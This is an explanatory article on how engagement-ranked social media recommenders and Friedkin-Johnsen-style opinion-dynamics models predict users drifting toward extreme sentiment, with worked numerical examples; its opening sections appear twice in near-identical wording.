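# Engagement-ranked feeds and the drift of users toward extreme sentiment: models and evidence

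## Engagement ranking, opinion-dynamics models and stubborn users

Social media platforms decide what each user sees with a recommender, an algorithm that selects and orders posts. Many recommenders rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, shares, comments or viewing time each post will probably get from that user. Some mathematical models predict that ranking a feed for engagement alone will shift connected users toward strong negative emotion, and that a few users who never change will increase this shift.

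The prediction combines research on recommenders with opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's views change as they influence one another. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes work that uses both as limited but growing rapidly.

### How a feed ranks posts

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how platforms usually rank posts. The platform logs what users did with past posts. Engineers train a model on those logs to score each post by how likely a given user is to react to it, given the context (time of day, device, recent activity). The system scores a large set of candidate posts and shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order.

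A classic way to compute the score is to give each user and each post a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, then multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products. With two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.2) and a post at (0.8, 0.1) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A post at (0.1, 0.9) gives the same user 0.27 and ranks lower. Training sets these numbers from past behaviour, and nobody labels them. If angry posts draw more comments, one of the numbers can come to track anger even if no engineer intended it. Current systems use neural networks, but as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, many still compare users and posts through lists of numbers in this way.

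Engagement-only ranking scores items solely by users' predicted reactions. This is an idealisation, since De Pasquale and colleagues write that most recommenders are optimised "primarily" for engagement, which leaves room for other aims. Theorists simplify further by replacing the trained score with an engagement function, a formula for how likely a user in a given state is to react to a given item. They also distinguish a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, from a planning recommender, which predicts how its choices will change users and exploits those changes. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce a planning recommender, but De Pasquale and colleagues call such methods largely experimental and not yet widely deployed.

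Engagement-ranked feeds learn from users' reactions to earlier posts, which creates a feedback loop that can work in two ways. In the first, a bored user may click one angry post, see more of them, and click a few because they are at the top of the screen. The system then estimates a stronger preference for angry posts, although the user's preferences haven't changed. The prediction that users drift toward extreme sentiment depends on a second loop, in which the posts change the user, whose changed reactions then alter the feed. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled this second loop for a single reader of a news aggregator and found that it favoured more extreme opinions. Their model didn't include influence between users, which requires a network model.

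### From averaging to stubbornness

The oldest such model goes back to the social psychologist John French in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

$$x(t+1) = W x(t)$$

The list x(t) holds everybody's opinion at step t. The table W holds the weights, with one row per person, and each row adds up to 1.

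Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks*, work through French's example of three people in a line. The person in the middle hears both neighbours, the outer two hear only the middle person, and each gives equal weight to everyone they hear, including themselves. If their opinions start at 0, 1 and 0, they move to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.50 after one step, and eventually all settle at 3/7, or about 0.43. The middle person's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the outcome and each neighbour's for 2/7, because the middle person has a larger audience.

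In this model, the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. If everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and each person gives their own view at least some weight, the whole group ends in agreement. Real groups often don't reach agreement, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a model community that splits into two camps.

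Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, offered a way to keep disagreement alive, though only disagreement that was already there. People keep averaging, but each also holds on to where they began. In the notation that recent work on recommenders uses, the Friedkin-Johnsen model is

$$x(t+1) = (I - \Lambda) W x(t) + \Lambda x(0)$$

- x(t) is the list of users' states at step t, each between 0 and 1, and x(0) is the list of starting states.
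- W is the table of influence weights, as before.
- Λ is a table with one number per user on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. User i's number, λᵢ, is that user's stubbornness: the weight, from 0 to 1, that the user keeps on their own starting view.
- I is the identity matrix, so I − Λ holds what is left over for social influence.

A user with λ = 0 averages exactly as in DeGroot's model, and a user with λ = 1 never moves. A stubborn extremist is a user with λ = 1 whose fixed state lies at an end of the scale. Papers define λ in opposite ways. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, use it for stubbornness, as here. Proskurnikov and Tempo use it for susceptibility, as do Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) in *Opinion Dynamics*.

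Two users are enough to see the model work. Ada is a stubborn extremist at 1. Ben starts at 0.2 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and divides his attention equally between Ada and himself. Each new state of Ben's is then

0.8 × (0.5 × Ben's current state + 0.5 × 1) + 0.2 × 0.2,

which simplifies to 0.4 × his current state + 0.44. He goes from 0.20 to 0.52, then to 0.65, then to 0.70, and he settles at 0.73. Ada has pulled him two thirds of the way from his start to hers. Friedkin and Johnsen derived this result for any pair in which one person is fixed: the other moves by a constant fraction of the initial gap. If Ben had no stubbornness at all, he would go 0.20, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and on toward 1. His small attachment to his own starting view is the only thing that stops him short of Ada.

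Sprenger and colleagues note that the states also settle in larger networks if every user is either somewhat stubborn or influenced, directly or through other users, by someone who is. Each final state is then a weighted average of starting states. Sprenger and colleagues add a recommender as one more member of the network, whose "opinion" is the position of whatever item it recommends.

Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the Friedkin-Johnsen model, unlike many of its rivals, has experimental support in small and medium-sized groups. But opinions that people reach by arguing in a discussion group are very different from moods in a feed with millions of users.

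### When the number stands for emotion

In the model of Sprenger and colleagues, x is an opinion on one divisive topic, from strong disagreement at 0 to strong agreement at 1. *Learning to Control Misinformation* (Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale, 2025) keeps the equation but uses x for sentiment intensity, from neutral or positive at 0 to highly emotional and negative at 1. Friedkin and Johnsen had already included "sentiments" in their definition of opinions, alongside beliefs and preferences. The new definition of x changes the meaning of the equation in several places.

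An opinion scale has an extreme at each end and moderation in the middle, while a sentiment scale runs from calm at 0 to a single extreme at 1. Two people who are furious with each other over immigration sit at opposite ends of the opinion scale, but both sit at 1 on the sentiment scale. A sentiment model can show a population growing angrier, but not whom people are angry at. Its single number also combines how unpleasant a feeling is (valence) with how stirred up the person is (arousal).

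Averaging also needs a new justification when opinion-dynamics models are applied to sentiment. Users move toward their neighbours' opinions through persuasion or conformity, but a similar shift in sentiment has to come from emotional contagion, which evidence of persuasion or conformity does not establish.

If x(0) is meant as a mood, I think the anchor is the part of the model that fits worst; x(0) reads more naturally as a temperament. Anger usually subsides by itself, but the equation has no term for this. Its only restoring force is the pull back to x(0), which is proportional to stubbornness, so a user with λ = 0 who logged off and listened to nobody would stay exactly as angry forever.

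## Engagement ranking, opinion-dynamics models and stubborn users

Social media platforms use recommenders, algorithms that pick posts from a large pool and order them for each user. Many recommenders rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, shares, comments or seconds of watching that a post will probably draw from that user. In some mathematical models, ranking a feed by engagement alone moves connected users toward strong negative emotion, and a few users who never change make the shift larger.

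The prediction combines research on recommenders with opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's views change as they influence one another. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes research combining the two fields as limited but growing rapidly.

### How a feed ranks posts

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the usual procedure for ranking a feed. The platform logs what users did with past posts. Engineers train a model on those logs to estimate how likely a user is to react to a post in a given context (time of day, device, recent activity). The system uses this estimate to score a large set of candidate posts, then shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order.

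One classic way to compute the score gives each user and each post a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With two numbers instead of 20, a user at (0.9, 0.2) and a post at (0.8, 0.1) score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A post at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27 for the same user and ranks lower. Training sets these numbers from past behaviour, and nobody labels them. If angry posts draw more comments, one of the numbers can come to track anger even if no engineer intended it. Current systems use neural networks, but many still combine lists of user and post numbers this way.

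Engagement-only ranking scores items solely by predicted reactions. This is an idealisation, because De Pasquale and colleagues describe engagement as the primary objective of most recommenders, which leaves room for other aims. Theorists simplify further by replacing the trained score with an engagement function, a formula for how likely a user in a given state is to react to a given item. They also distinguish a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, from a planning recommender, which predicts how its choices will change users and exploits those changes. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce a planning recommender, but De Pasquale and colleagues call such methods largely experimental.

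Users' reactions to today's feed become training data for tomorrow's, a feedback loop that can run even if the user never changes. Suppose a bored user clicks one furious post. The system shows more furious posts, and the user clicks a few because they are at the top of the screen. The system's estimate of the user's taste for such posts rises, although the taste itself hasn't changed. For users to drift toward extreme sentiment, the posts must also change the users, whose changed reactions then alter the feed. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled that fuller loop for a single reader of a news aggregator and found that it favoured more extreme opinions. Their model did not include the reader's friends, whose influence would require a network model.

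### From averaging to stubbornness

The oldest such model goes back to the social psychologist John French in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot later generalised it. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

$$x(t+1) = W x(t)$$

The list x(t) holds each person's opinion at step t. The table W holds the weights, with one row per person, and each row adds up to 1.

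*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes French's example of three people in a line. The middle person hears both neighbours, while the outer two hear only the middle person. At each step, everyone takes the average of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. If they start at 0, 1 and 0, they move to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.50 after one step, and eventually all settle at 3/7, or about 0.43. The middle person's starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the outcome and each neighbour's has 2/7, because more people hear the middle person.

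In this model, the range of opinions in the group can never extend upward or downward. If everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and each person gives their own view at least some weight, they all end in agreement. Real groups often don't, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a model community that splits into two camps.

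Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, offered a way to keep disagreement alive, though only disagreement that was already there. People go on averaging, but each also holds on to where they began. In the notation of recent work on recommenders, the Friedkin-Johnsen model is

$$x(t+1) = (I - \Lambda) W x(t) + \Lambda x(0)$$

- x(t) is the list of users' states at step t, each between 0 and 1, and x(0) is the list of starting states.
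- W is the table of influence weights, as before.
- Λ is a table with one number per user on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. User i's number, λᵢ, is that user's stubbornness: the weight, from 0 to 1, that the user keeps on their own starting view.
- I is the identity matrix, so I − Λ holds what is left over for social influence.

A user with λ = 0 averages exactly as in DeGroot's model. A user with λ = 1 never changes opinion, and is a stubborn extremist if that opinion lies at the end of the scale. Papers define λ in opposite ways. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) uses it for stubbornness. Proskurnikov and Tempo, as well as Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) in *Opinion Dynamics*, use it for susceptibility, which is the reverse.

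Two users are enough to see the model work. Ada is a stubborn extremist at 1. Ben starts at 0.2 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and divides his attention equally between Ada and himself. His next state is always

0.8 × (0.5 × his current state + 0.5 × 1) + 0.2 × 0.2,

which simplifies to 0.4 × his current state + 0.44. He goes from 0.20 to 0.52, then to 0.65, then to 0.70, and he settles at 0.73. Ada has pulled him two thirds of the way from his start to hers. Friedkin and Johnsen derived the general rule for a pair in which one person is fixed: the other moves by a constant fraction of the initial gap. With no stubbornness at all, Ben would go 0.20, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and on toward 1. His small attachment to his own starting view is the only thing that stops him short of Ada.

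Sprenger and colleagues note that opinions in larger networks also settle if every user is either somewhat stubborn or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. Each user's final opinion is then a weighted average of the starting opinions. They add a recommender by treating it as one more member of the network, whose "opinion" is the position of whatever item it recommends.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has experimental support in small and medium-sized groups, which Proskurnikov and Tempo point out is more than many rival models have. But the experiments studied opinions that people reached through argument in discussion groups, which are very different from the moods of millions of users on a feed.

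### When the number stands for emotion

In Sprenger and colleagues' model, x is an opinion on one divisive topic, from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, keep the equation but use x for sentiment intensity, from 0 (neutral or positive) to 1 (highly emotional and negative). This changes what several parts of the equation mean.

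An opinion scale has an extreme at each end and moderation in the middle, whereas a sentiment scale runs from calm to a single extreme. Two people who are furious with each other over immigration could sit at opposite ends of the opinion scale, 0 and 1, but both would sit at 1 on the sentiment scale. A sentiment model can therefore represent a whole population growing angrier, but it cannot show whom people are angry at. Its single number also combines how unpleasant a feeling is (valence) with how stirred up the person is (arousal).

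Averaging also needs a new justification when an opinion model is applied to sentiment. People move toward their neighbours' opinions through persuasion or conformity, but a similar shift in sentiment has to come from emotional contagion, and evidence for persuasion does not show that such contagion occurs.

The anchor, x(0), is the part of the model that fits feelings worst. It makes sense as a conviction, but works as a feeling only if it stands for something like temperament. Anger usually subsides by itself, but the equation's only restoring force is the pull back to x(0), which is proportional to stubbornness, λ. A user with λ = 0 who logged off and listened to nobody would therefore stay exactly as angry forever.

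### Four things called drift

Writers on this subject use "drift to extremes" for at least four different outcomes. Ada and Ben's case produces two of them.

| Meaning | What to compare | Ada and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A higher average | The group's mean, before and after | Yes: 0.60 to 0.87 |
| A state beyond one's own starting point | Each user's final state with that user's first | Yes, for Ben: 0.20 to 0.73 |
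| A state beyond everyone's starting range | Each final state with the highest and lowest first states | No: the range was 0.20 to 1 |
| Polarisation | The distance between groups | No: the gap shrank from 0.80 to 0.27 |

Of the four, a higher average is the weakest evidence against a feed. In French's three-person example, the mean rose from 0.33 to 0.43 without a recommender or any stubborn people. Sociologists call a change in the mean a choice shift, and Friedkin (1999) argued in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* that unequal influence between people produces such shifts everywhere. For example, if the most influential person in a network is also the angriest, average anger rises.

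In a Friedkin-Johnsen network with no outside input, users' states always stay between the lowest and highest initial states. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) calls this the containment property. It holds because the model updates states by weighted averaging, and a weighted average of numbers between 0.2 and 0.7 also lies between 0.2 and 0.7. If users in a model move outside this starting range, something other than mutual influence must have moved them, such as recommended content from outside the range. When a stubborn extremist starts at 1, the range already reaches the top of the scale, so no user can move above it to reveal such an influence.

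Opinions can polarise without changing the average. De Pasquale and colleagues give a toy example in which users start between 0.3 and 0.7, and a recommender shows everyone above 0.5 content at 1 and everyone else content at 0. If each item moves a user a tenth of the way towards it, a user at 0.60 goes to 0.64 and then 0.68, while a user at 0.40 goes to 0.36 and then 0.32. The two groups approach 1 and 0, outside the starting range, while the mean stays near 0.5.

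Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) count nine senses of "polarisation" in *Understanding Polarization*. Social psychologists use "group polarization" for a group that moves together to a more extreme consensus. To avoid confusion with that usage, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, call the splitting of a population into two camps "bi-polarization".

### The links in the prediction

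The prediction that engagement-ranked feeds move users toward extreme sentiment depends on five claims: emotional content earns more engagement, ranking for engagement therefore shows users more of it, exposure to it changes how users feel, those users influence others, and stubborn extremists keep the process going. Each claim could be true even if the next is false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

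Researchers can test whether emotional posts get more reactions by scoring posts for emotion and counting the reactions to each. But the counts also depend on ranking, because posts that a platform has already placed at the top get more reactions whatever their tone. Randomising a post's wording or position removes this problem.

Whether engagement ranking shows users more extreme posts depends on why people engage. Under confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer content close to one's present view, a calm user engages most with calm posts, and a recommender that has learned this will supply them. Under negativity bias, the tendency to give more attention to negative content, the same user gets angrier posts than their own state would suggest. Theorists mostly build confirmation bias into the engagement function. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since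 people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. An audit can test directly whether engagement ranking favors more extreme posts by taking the posts available to one user at one moment and comparing their engagement-ranked order with their chronological order.

For the third, the best evidence would come from a randomised experiment that changes what people see and then asks them how they feel. Scoring their later posts is less reliable, since people may write angrily to fit in. *Polarization on Social Media* reports a broadly similar experiment, which measured the opinions of respondents recruited on Facebook before and after exposure to content to estimate how strongly it attracted or repelled them. The sentiment models need the same measurement for emotion rather than opinion.

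Influence between users is hard to measure. Friends resemble each other before they talk, and they see the same news, so two friends who grow angry in the same week may not have affected each other. An experiment can separate influence from these other causes by changing one user's feed at random and measuring how the sentiment of that user's friends changes. Most feed experiments instead compare treated with untreated users. If influence spreads between the two groups, it reduces the difference between them, and the experiment misses part of the effect.

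Testing the claim about stubborn extremists requires following the same accounts over months, because the model assumes users whose tone stays the same whatever they see. An account that posts abuse to gain followers would look identical to a stubborn one on any given day, but it would change if the rewards changed. The effect of stubborn users also depends on where they sit on the scale. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example in which two stubborn people hold views on either side of a third person, who weighs all three views equally and ends exactly halfway between them. Stubborn users at opposite ends of an opinion scale can therefore keep others in the middle. On a sentiment scale with only one extreme, the users who offset the stubborn extremists would have to be calm and equally stubborn.

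Even good evidence that every link exists would not settle the size of the effect, which depends on the product of the links' strengths. Suppose some outside event raises users' average sentiment by 0.10, the feed's tone rises by half as much as its users', and users take on a tenth of any rise in the feed. Repeated passes through this loop would increase the original 0.10 to about 0.105, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If both fractions were nine tenths, the total rise would be about 0.53. Calibration means putting measured values like these into a model, and validation means checking the model's overall output against what happened in a real population. Flache and colleagues found in 2017 that the field had a great many models and very little of either.

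## Theory: one user and one recommender

Rossi and colleagues simulated a single news reader who is shown up to 5,000 articles, all about one contested issue such as immigration. The reader has no friends in the model, so any difference in results between a personalised feed and a random one must come from the recommender.

### The rules

The user's opinion, o, runs from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour), with 0 as neutral. Every article takes one of the two extreme positions, so its position, p, is either +1 (a "pro" article) or −1 (an "anti" article). The recommender shows one article at a time, and after each one the user's opinion changes:

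$$o(t+1) = \alpha\, o(0) + \beta\, o(t) + \gamma\, p(t)$$

The weight α applies to the starting opinion, β to the current opinion, and γ to the article, and the three add up to 1. The update rule is close to Friedkin-Johnsen, with an article in place of the neighbours. The model assumes that seeing the headline is enough to change the user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks.

A user with opinion o clicks an article with position p (+1 for pro, −1 for anti) with probability ½ + ½op, a simple form of confirmation bias. A user at 0.3 clicks 65% of pro articles and 35% of anti articles. A neutral user clicks half of all articles, and a user at +1 clicks every pro article and no anti ones.

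The recommender keeps a running score for each side, pro and anti, equal to the share of that side's articles that the user has clicked. It begins by showing one article from each side, in random order. After that, it shows an article from the side with the higher score with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε, picking a side at random if the scores are tied. Occasionally showing the lower-scoring side is called exploration, and it lets the recommender detect changes in the user's tastes. The recommender is myopic and does not estimate the user's opinion.

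### One user, two destinations

In most simulations, one side ended up dominating the feed. Suppose it is the pro side. A share 1 − ε of the articles is then at +1 and a share ε at −1, so the average article is at 1 − 2ε. In the long run the user's average opinion stops changing, which means that the same o appears on both sides of the update:

o = αo(0) + βo + γ(1 − 2ε)

Since 1 − β equals α + γ, solving for o gives the long-run opinion under a mostly pro feed. A mostly anti feed reverses the sign of the article term:

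$$o_{\text{pro}} = \frac{\alpha\, o(0) + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma} \qquad o_{\text{anti}} = \frac{\alpha\, o(0) - \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

Both are weighted averages of where the user started and where the average article is.

In one of the paper's examples, α and γ are both 0.15, ε is 0.05 and the user starts at 0.3. The average article in a pro feed is at 0.9, and the user settles at (0.045 + 0.135)/0.30 = 0.6, twice as favourable as at the start. In an anti feed, the same algorithm leaves the same user mildly opposed, at −0.3. If the recommender chose at random, the average article would be at 0 and the user would settle at 0.15.

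These figures are averages over time, and the opinion itself keeps fluctuating. In the pro feed, it rises to nearly 0.65 during a long run of pro articles. One anti headline then lowers it to about 0.35, and it starts to rise again.

### How early clicks decide the side

The recommender can settle on an anti feed even though the user starts out mildly in favour, because it begins with very little data. Under the model's rules, after the first two articles the pro side has the higher score about 41% of the time, the anti side has it about 13% of the time, and the scores are tied in the remaining 46%.

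An anti lead can then sustain itself. The feed fills with anti articles, and two in a row move this user from 0.3 to roughly neutral. Once the user's opinion has settled around −0.3, they click 65% of anti articles and 35% of pro ones. The recommender's scores now match the user's taste, but the feed produced that taste. An early lead can also be reversed. Rossi and colleagues show one run in which anti articles were more common at first and pro articles later took over.

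The stronger a user's starting opinion, the less the outcome depends on chance. An anti feed can persist only if it brings the user's opinion below 0, which requires a starting opinion below (γ/α)(1 − 2ε). In the example that limit is 0.9, so almost any user could end up with either feed. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10 the limit falls to 0.45, and a user who starts at 0.6 should always end up with a pro feed. The limits matched simulations with 1,000 runs for each starting opinion.

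The anti outcome also depends on how fast opinions move, which the long-run formulas don't show because they depend only on the ratio of α to γ. If both weights were a hundred times smaller, the formulas would still give 0.6 and −0.3, but the user would need about 230 anti articles, instead of two, to go from 0.3 to neutral. By then the recommender would have shown about a dozen pro articles and would probably have detected that the user clicks them more often. An accidental reversal therefore requires opinions to change faster than the recommender can correct its early estimate of what the user clicks. That seems unlikely for settled political convictions, and more plausible for a passing mood.

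### What randomness costs

The click rate in the pro feed is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)o, which is 0.77 for the user at 0.6. Under random recommendations it is 0.5. More extreme users click more because every article is extreme, so a moderate user never gets a close match. More extreme opinions therefore raise the recommender's click rate, even though its rules are not designed to produce them.

Raising ε works as a brake. The table applies the formulas to the same user, who starts at 0.3.

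| ε | Opinion, pro feed | Click rate, pro feed | Opinion, anti feed | Click rate, anti feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.770 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.675 | −0.20 | 0.570 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.600 | −0.10 | 0.525 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.545 | cannot last | – |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 0.500 | – | – |

Randomness reduces clicks because the user gets more unwanted articles and also becomes less keen on the wanted ones. A platform that explores very little loses the most clicks when it first adds randomness. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the pro-feed opinion by 0.10 and the click rate by 9.5 percentage points. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 lowers the opinion by the same amount but the click rate by only 5.5 points. Rossi and colleagues also prove that the relation between distorted opinions and extra clicks depends only on the user's weights and starting opinion, so changing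 ε moves the platform along this trade-off but can't improve it.

De Pasquale and colleagues found the same trade-off when they mixed random content into the feeds of 100 simulated users. They call randomisation "crude" and prefer a ranking that guarantees each viewpoint minimum exposure. Such a ranking can include items that add a new viewpoint but still suit the user's other interests, so it should lose fewer clicks than random content would.

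Whether more exploration moderates users can depend on how polarised the population already is. In the simulations of *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, less exploration increased engagement and generally made users who started near neutral more extreme. But when the population was already polarised, users became slightly more moderate, and less exploration strengthened that effect.

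Exploration also explains why the most extreme users become slightly milder. A user in a pro feed moves toward the average article, which is at 0.9 when ε is 0.05 because one article in twenty is anti. Someone who starts at 0.5 therefore moves up to 0.7, while someone who starts at 1 moves down to 0.95. Users can also become milder if they get a feed that opposes their initial view. For example, a user who starts at 0.6 and gets an anti feed ends at −0.15, which is on the other side of neutral but closer to it. Most of the simulated users still became more extreme.

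### Large personal shifts behind a stable population

If one user's opinion moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and another's moves from 0.6 to 0.3, a survey of the distribution of opinions will show no change. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) studied how much individual opinions can move while the distribution stays stable. They kept the same opinion update but let articles take any position on an unlimited scale. Users respond better to articles closer to their own opinion. The recommender repeats the article with the best response so far, and at fixed intervals it tries a new one at random.

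The clearest case is a recommender that never explores after its first attempt. It keeps showing each user articles at one randomly chosen position, and the user's opinion settles at a weighted average of that position and their starting opinion. Suppose that starting opinions and articles follow the same bell curve, centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. If users have almost no attachment to their starting opinions, each one ends up practically at the position of a random article, so the distribution of opinions across the population does not change. Yet the average squared shift per user is 2σ², the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same bell curve. With σ = 0.5, that is a typical shift of about 0.71, and a user's starting opinion no longer helps predict their final one.

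Stronger attachment to the starting opinion makes the contrast smaller. If the starting opinion and the article count equally in the long run, as in the example with α = γ = 0.15, the typical user shifts by 0.71σ while the spread of the population shrinks from σ to 0.71σ. A survey would then suggest that opinions were converging, although some users had moved far outward. If the recommender explored at every step, both the shift and the spread would fall to 0.54σ, because random articles from different sides partly cancel out.

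Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with exploration intervals from 1 to 21 steps. When users had little attachment to their starting opinions, the settings with the largest personal shifts tended to have the smallest population shifts. The pattern faded as attachment increased.

The shifts stay hidden only if they cancel out. In another of the paper's simulations, users started between 0 and 2 while the articles centred on 0, and the whole distribution visibly moved toward the articles. Similarly, a feed that made nearly everyone angrier would raise the average, and repeated surveys of different people could detect it. If a feed made some people angrier and others calmer, researchers would need to follow the same people over time to detect the change.

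### Users who cut back

The users in these models never react to being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when they notice that their opinions have drifted. The full model includes a social network, but the mechanism is easiest to follow with one user. A click moves the user's opinion toward the article, as before, but if the user doesn't click, the opinion moves back toward its starting point.

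A passive user clicks with a constant probability. A reactive user divides their click probability by a fixed number after each step at which their opinion has moved at least a set distance from its starting point. If that number is 1.2, ten such cuts reduce a click probability of 0.9 to about 0.15.

If constant clicking would push the user's opinion past the tolerance, the click probability eventually falls to zero. While the probability stays fixed above zero, a long run of clicks will eventually occur by chance, push the opinion past the tolerance, and force the user to cut the probability again. The cuts therefore never stop, and without friends to influence them, the user returns to the starting opinion.

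Passive and reactive users can end up with very different opinions. Suppose a user starts at −1 and the recommender always shows content at +1, with weights of 0.4 on the starting opinion, 0.1 on the current one and 0.5 on the content. A passive user who clicks 90% of the time ends up almost exactly neutral on average, while a reactive user goes back to −1 but gives up all the content, so the platform loses all of that user's clicks. If each click adds one unit of enjoyment and each unit of drift subtracts one unit, cutting back is better in the long run only for users who put less than about 53% of the weight on enjoyment and the rest on avoiding drift.

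The result is closer to quitting than to moderation, because the reactive user never goes back to clicking more, even after their opinion has recovered. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave to future work policies that also raise the click probability. The user must also know exactly how far their opinion has moved, which is hard when the change is gradual.

### Headlines and two-sided news

Rossi and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that a headline can change a user's opinion without a click. The first is the psychologist Shelly Chaiken's theory that people often change their minds after minimal information and superficial judgement. The second is that the assumption isolates the recommender's effect. Every headline has the same influence whether the user likes it or not, so confirmation bias can affect opinions only by changing the feed. They also call the assumption conservative, arguing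 that the bias could only be stronger if users had to read an article to be influenced by it.

That is true for a random feed. If only clicked articles count, the user who starts at 0.3 clicks more pro articles than anti ones and stays at 0.30 on average, instead of falling to 0.15. In a pro feed, if skipped articles leave the opinion unchanged, the user settles at about 0.64, slightly above the original 0.60. If they move the opinion back toward its starting point, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, the user settles at about 0.58. Compared with a random feed, personalisation adds 0.34 or 0.28 to the user's opinion, down from 0.45 in the original model. The headline assumption therefore overstates how much of the final opinion is due to the recommender, at least in this example.

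*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* proposes, as a compromise for video feeds, that a video influences users in proportion to how much of it they watch. A user at 0.5 on the same −1 to +1 scale watches about 92% of a video at +1 and 8% of one at −1, so opposing videos have little effect. The headline assumption may be more reasonable for emotion than for opinion, since an angry headline can irritate someone who never opens the article.

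The case for treating content as two-sided is weaker. Rossi and colleagues point out that partisan news outlets slant their coverage to suit their audiences, which is a fair reason to treat political news this way. But the tone of posts varies by degree, and a user at 0.3 would have no reason to move if an article at 0.3 were available. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, opinions stayed largely unchanged when the recommender had eleven or more positions to choose from.

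Even with only two kinds of content, the model is not biased toward either end of the scale. If −1 stood for calm and +1 for anger, a user who started fairly calm would usually become calmer. A general drift toward anger would require something like negativity bias.

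## Theory: a network of users and a shared recommendation

When users influence one another, a feed can also change people who never open it by changing their friends who do. In the network model of Sprenger and colleagues, the recommender can show an item at any position from 0 to 1, but every user connected to the recommender gets the same item.

### The recommender as an artificial user

Users give the recommender some of their attention, just as they do their friends. Unlike the other members of the network, it doesn't average anyone's views by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, because an algorithm sets its position, u(t), at each step. The users' states then follow

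$$x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + \Lambda x(0)$$

- A is (I − Λ)W, the influence of users on one another after stubbornness has taken its share.
- B is a list with one number per user: the weight that the user gives the recommender, multiplied by 1 − λᵢ.
- Λx(0) is the pull back to the starting states, as before.

For each user, the weights on other users, on the item and on the starting state add up to 1, so every new state stays between 0 and 1.

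Take two users, Carla and Dan, who follow the same feed but don't know each other. Carla starts at 0.2 with a stubbornness of 0.1. Dan starts at 0.8 with a stubbornness of 0.5. Each divides their remaining attention equally between themselves and the feed, so their next states are

- Carla: 0.45 × her current state + 0.45 × the item + 0.02
- Dan: 0.25 × his current state + 0.25 × the item + 0.40

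Without the feed, both would hear only themselves and stay where they started.

### The myopic recommender shows the average

Sprenger and colleagues assume confirmation bias. The recommender therefore minimises an engagement cost, the sum of the squared distances between the users and the item:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - u)^2$$

They treat 1 − θ as the probability of engagement. This interpretation holds only for a single user, because θ is a sum over users and can reach 20 when there are 20 of them, but θ can still serve as a cost function for any number of users. They also assume that the recommender knows every user's opinion exactly.

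Writing x̄ for the users' average splits the cost into two parts:

$$\theta = n(\bar{x} - u)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The second part measures how much the users currently differ from one another, which the recommender cannot change by what it shows now. The first part is zero when u equals x̄, so a myopic recommender always shows the users' current average.

A user who listens to this feed is in effect listening a little to everybody on the platform. With 100 users, someone who gives the feed 20% of their attention gives an extra 0.2% to each user, including themselves. Sprenger and colleagues prove that the whole system is an ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen network with these extra links.

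For Carla and Dan, the first item is at 0.50, the next at 0.53 and the one after at 0.56. The feed eventually settles at 0.67, with Carla at 0.59 and Dan at 0.76. Their average has risen from 0.50 to 0.67 because Dan is more stubborn. He moved down by only 0.04, while Carla moved up by 0.39. The average rose even though neither is an extremist and the recommender does not favor high values.

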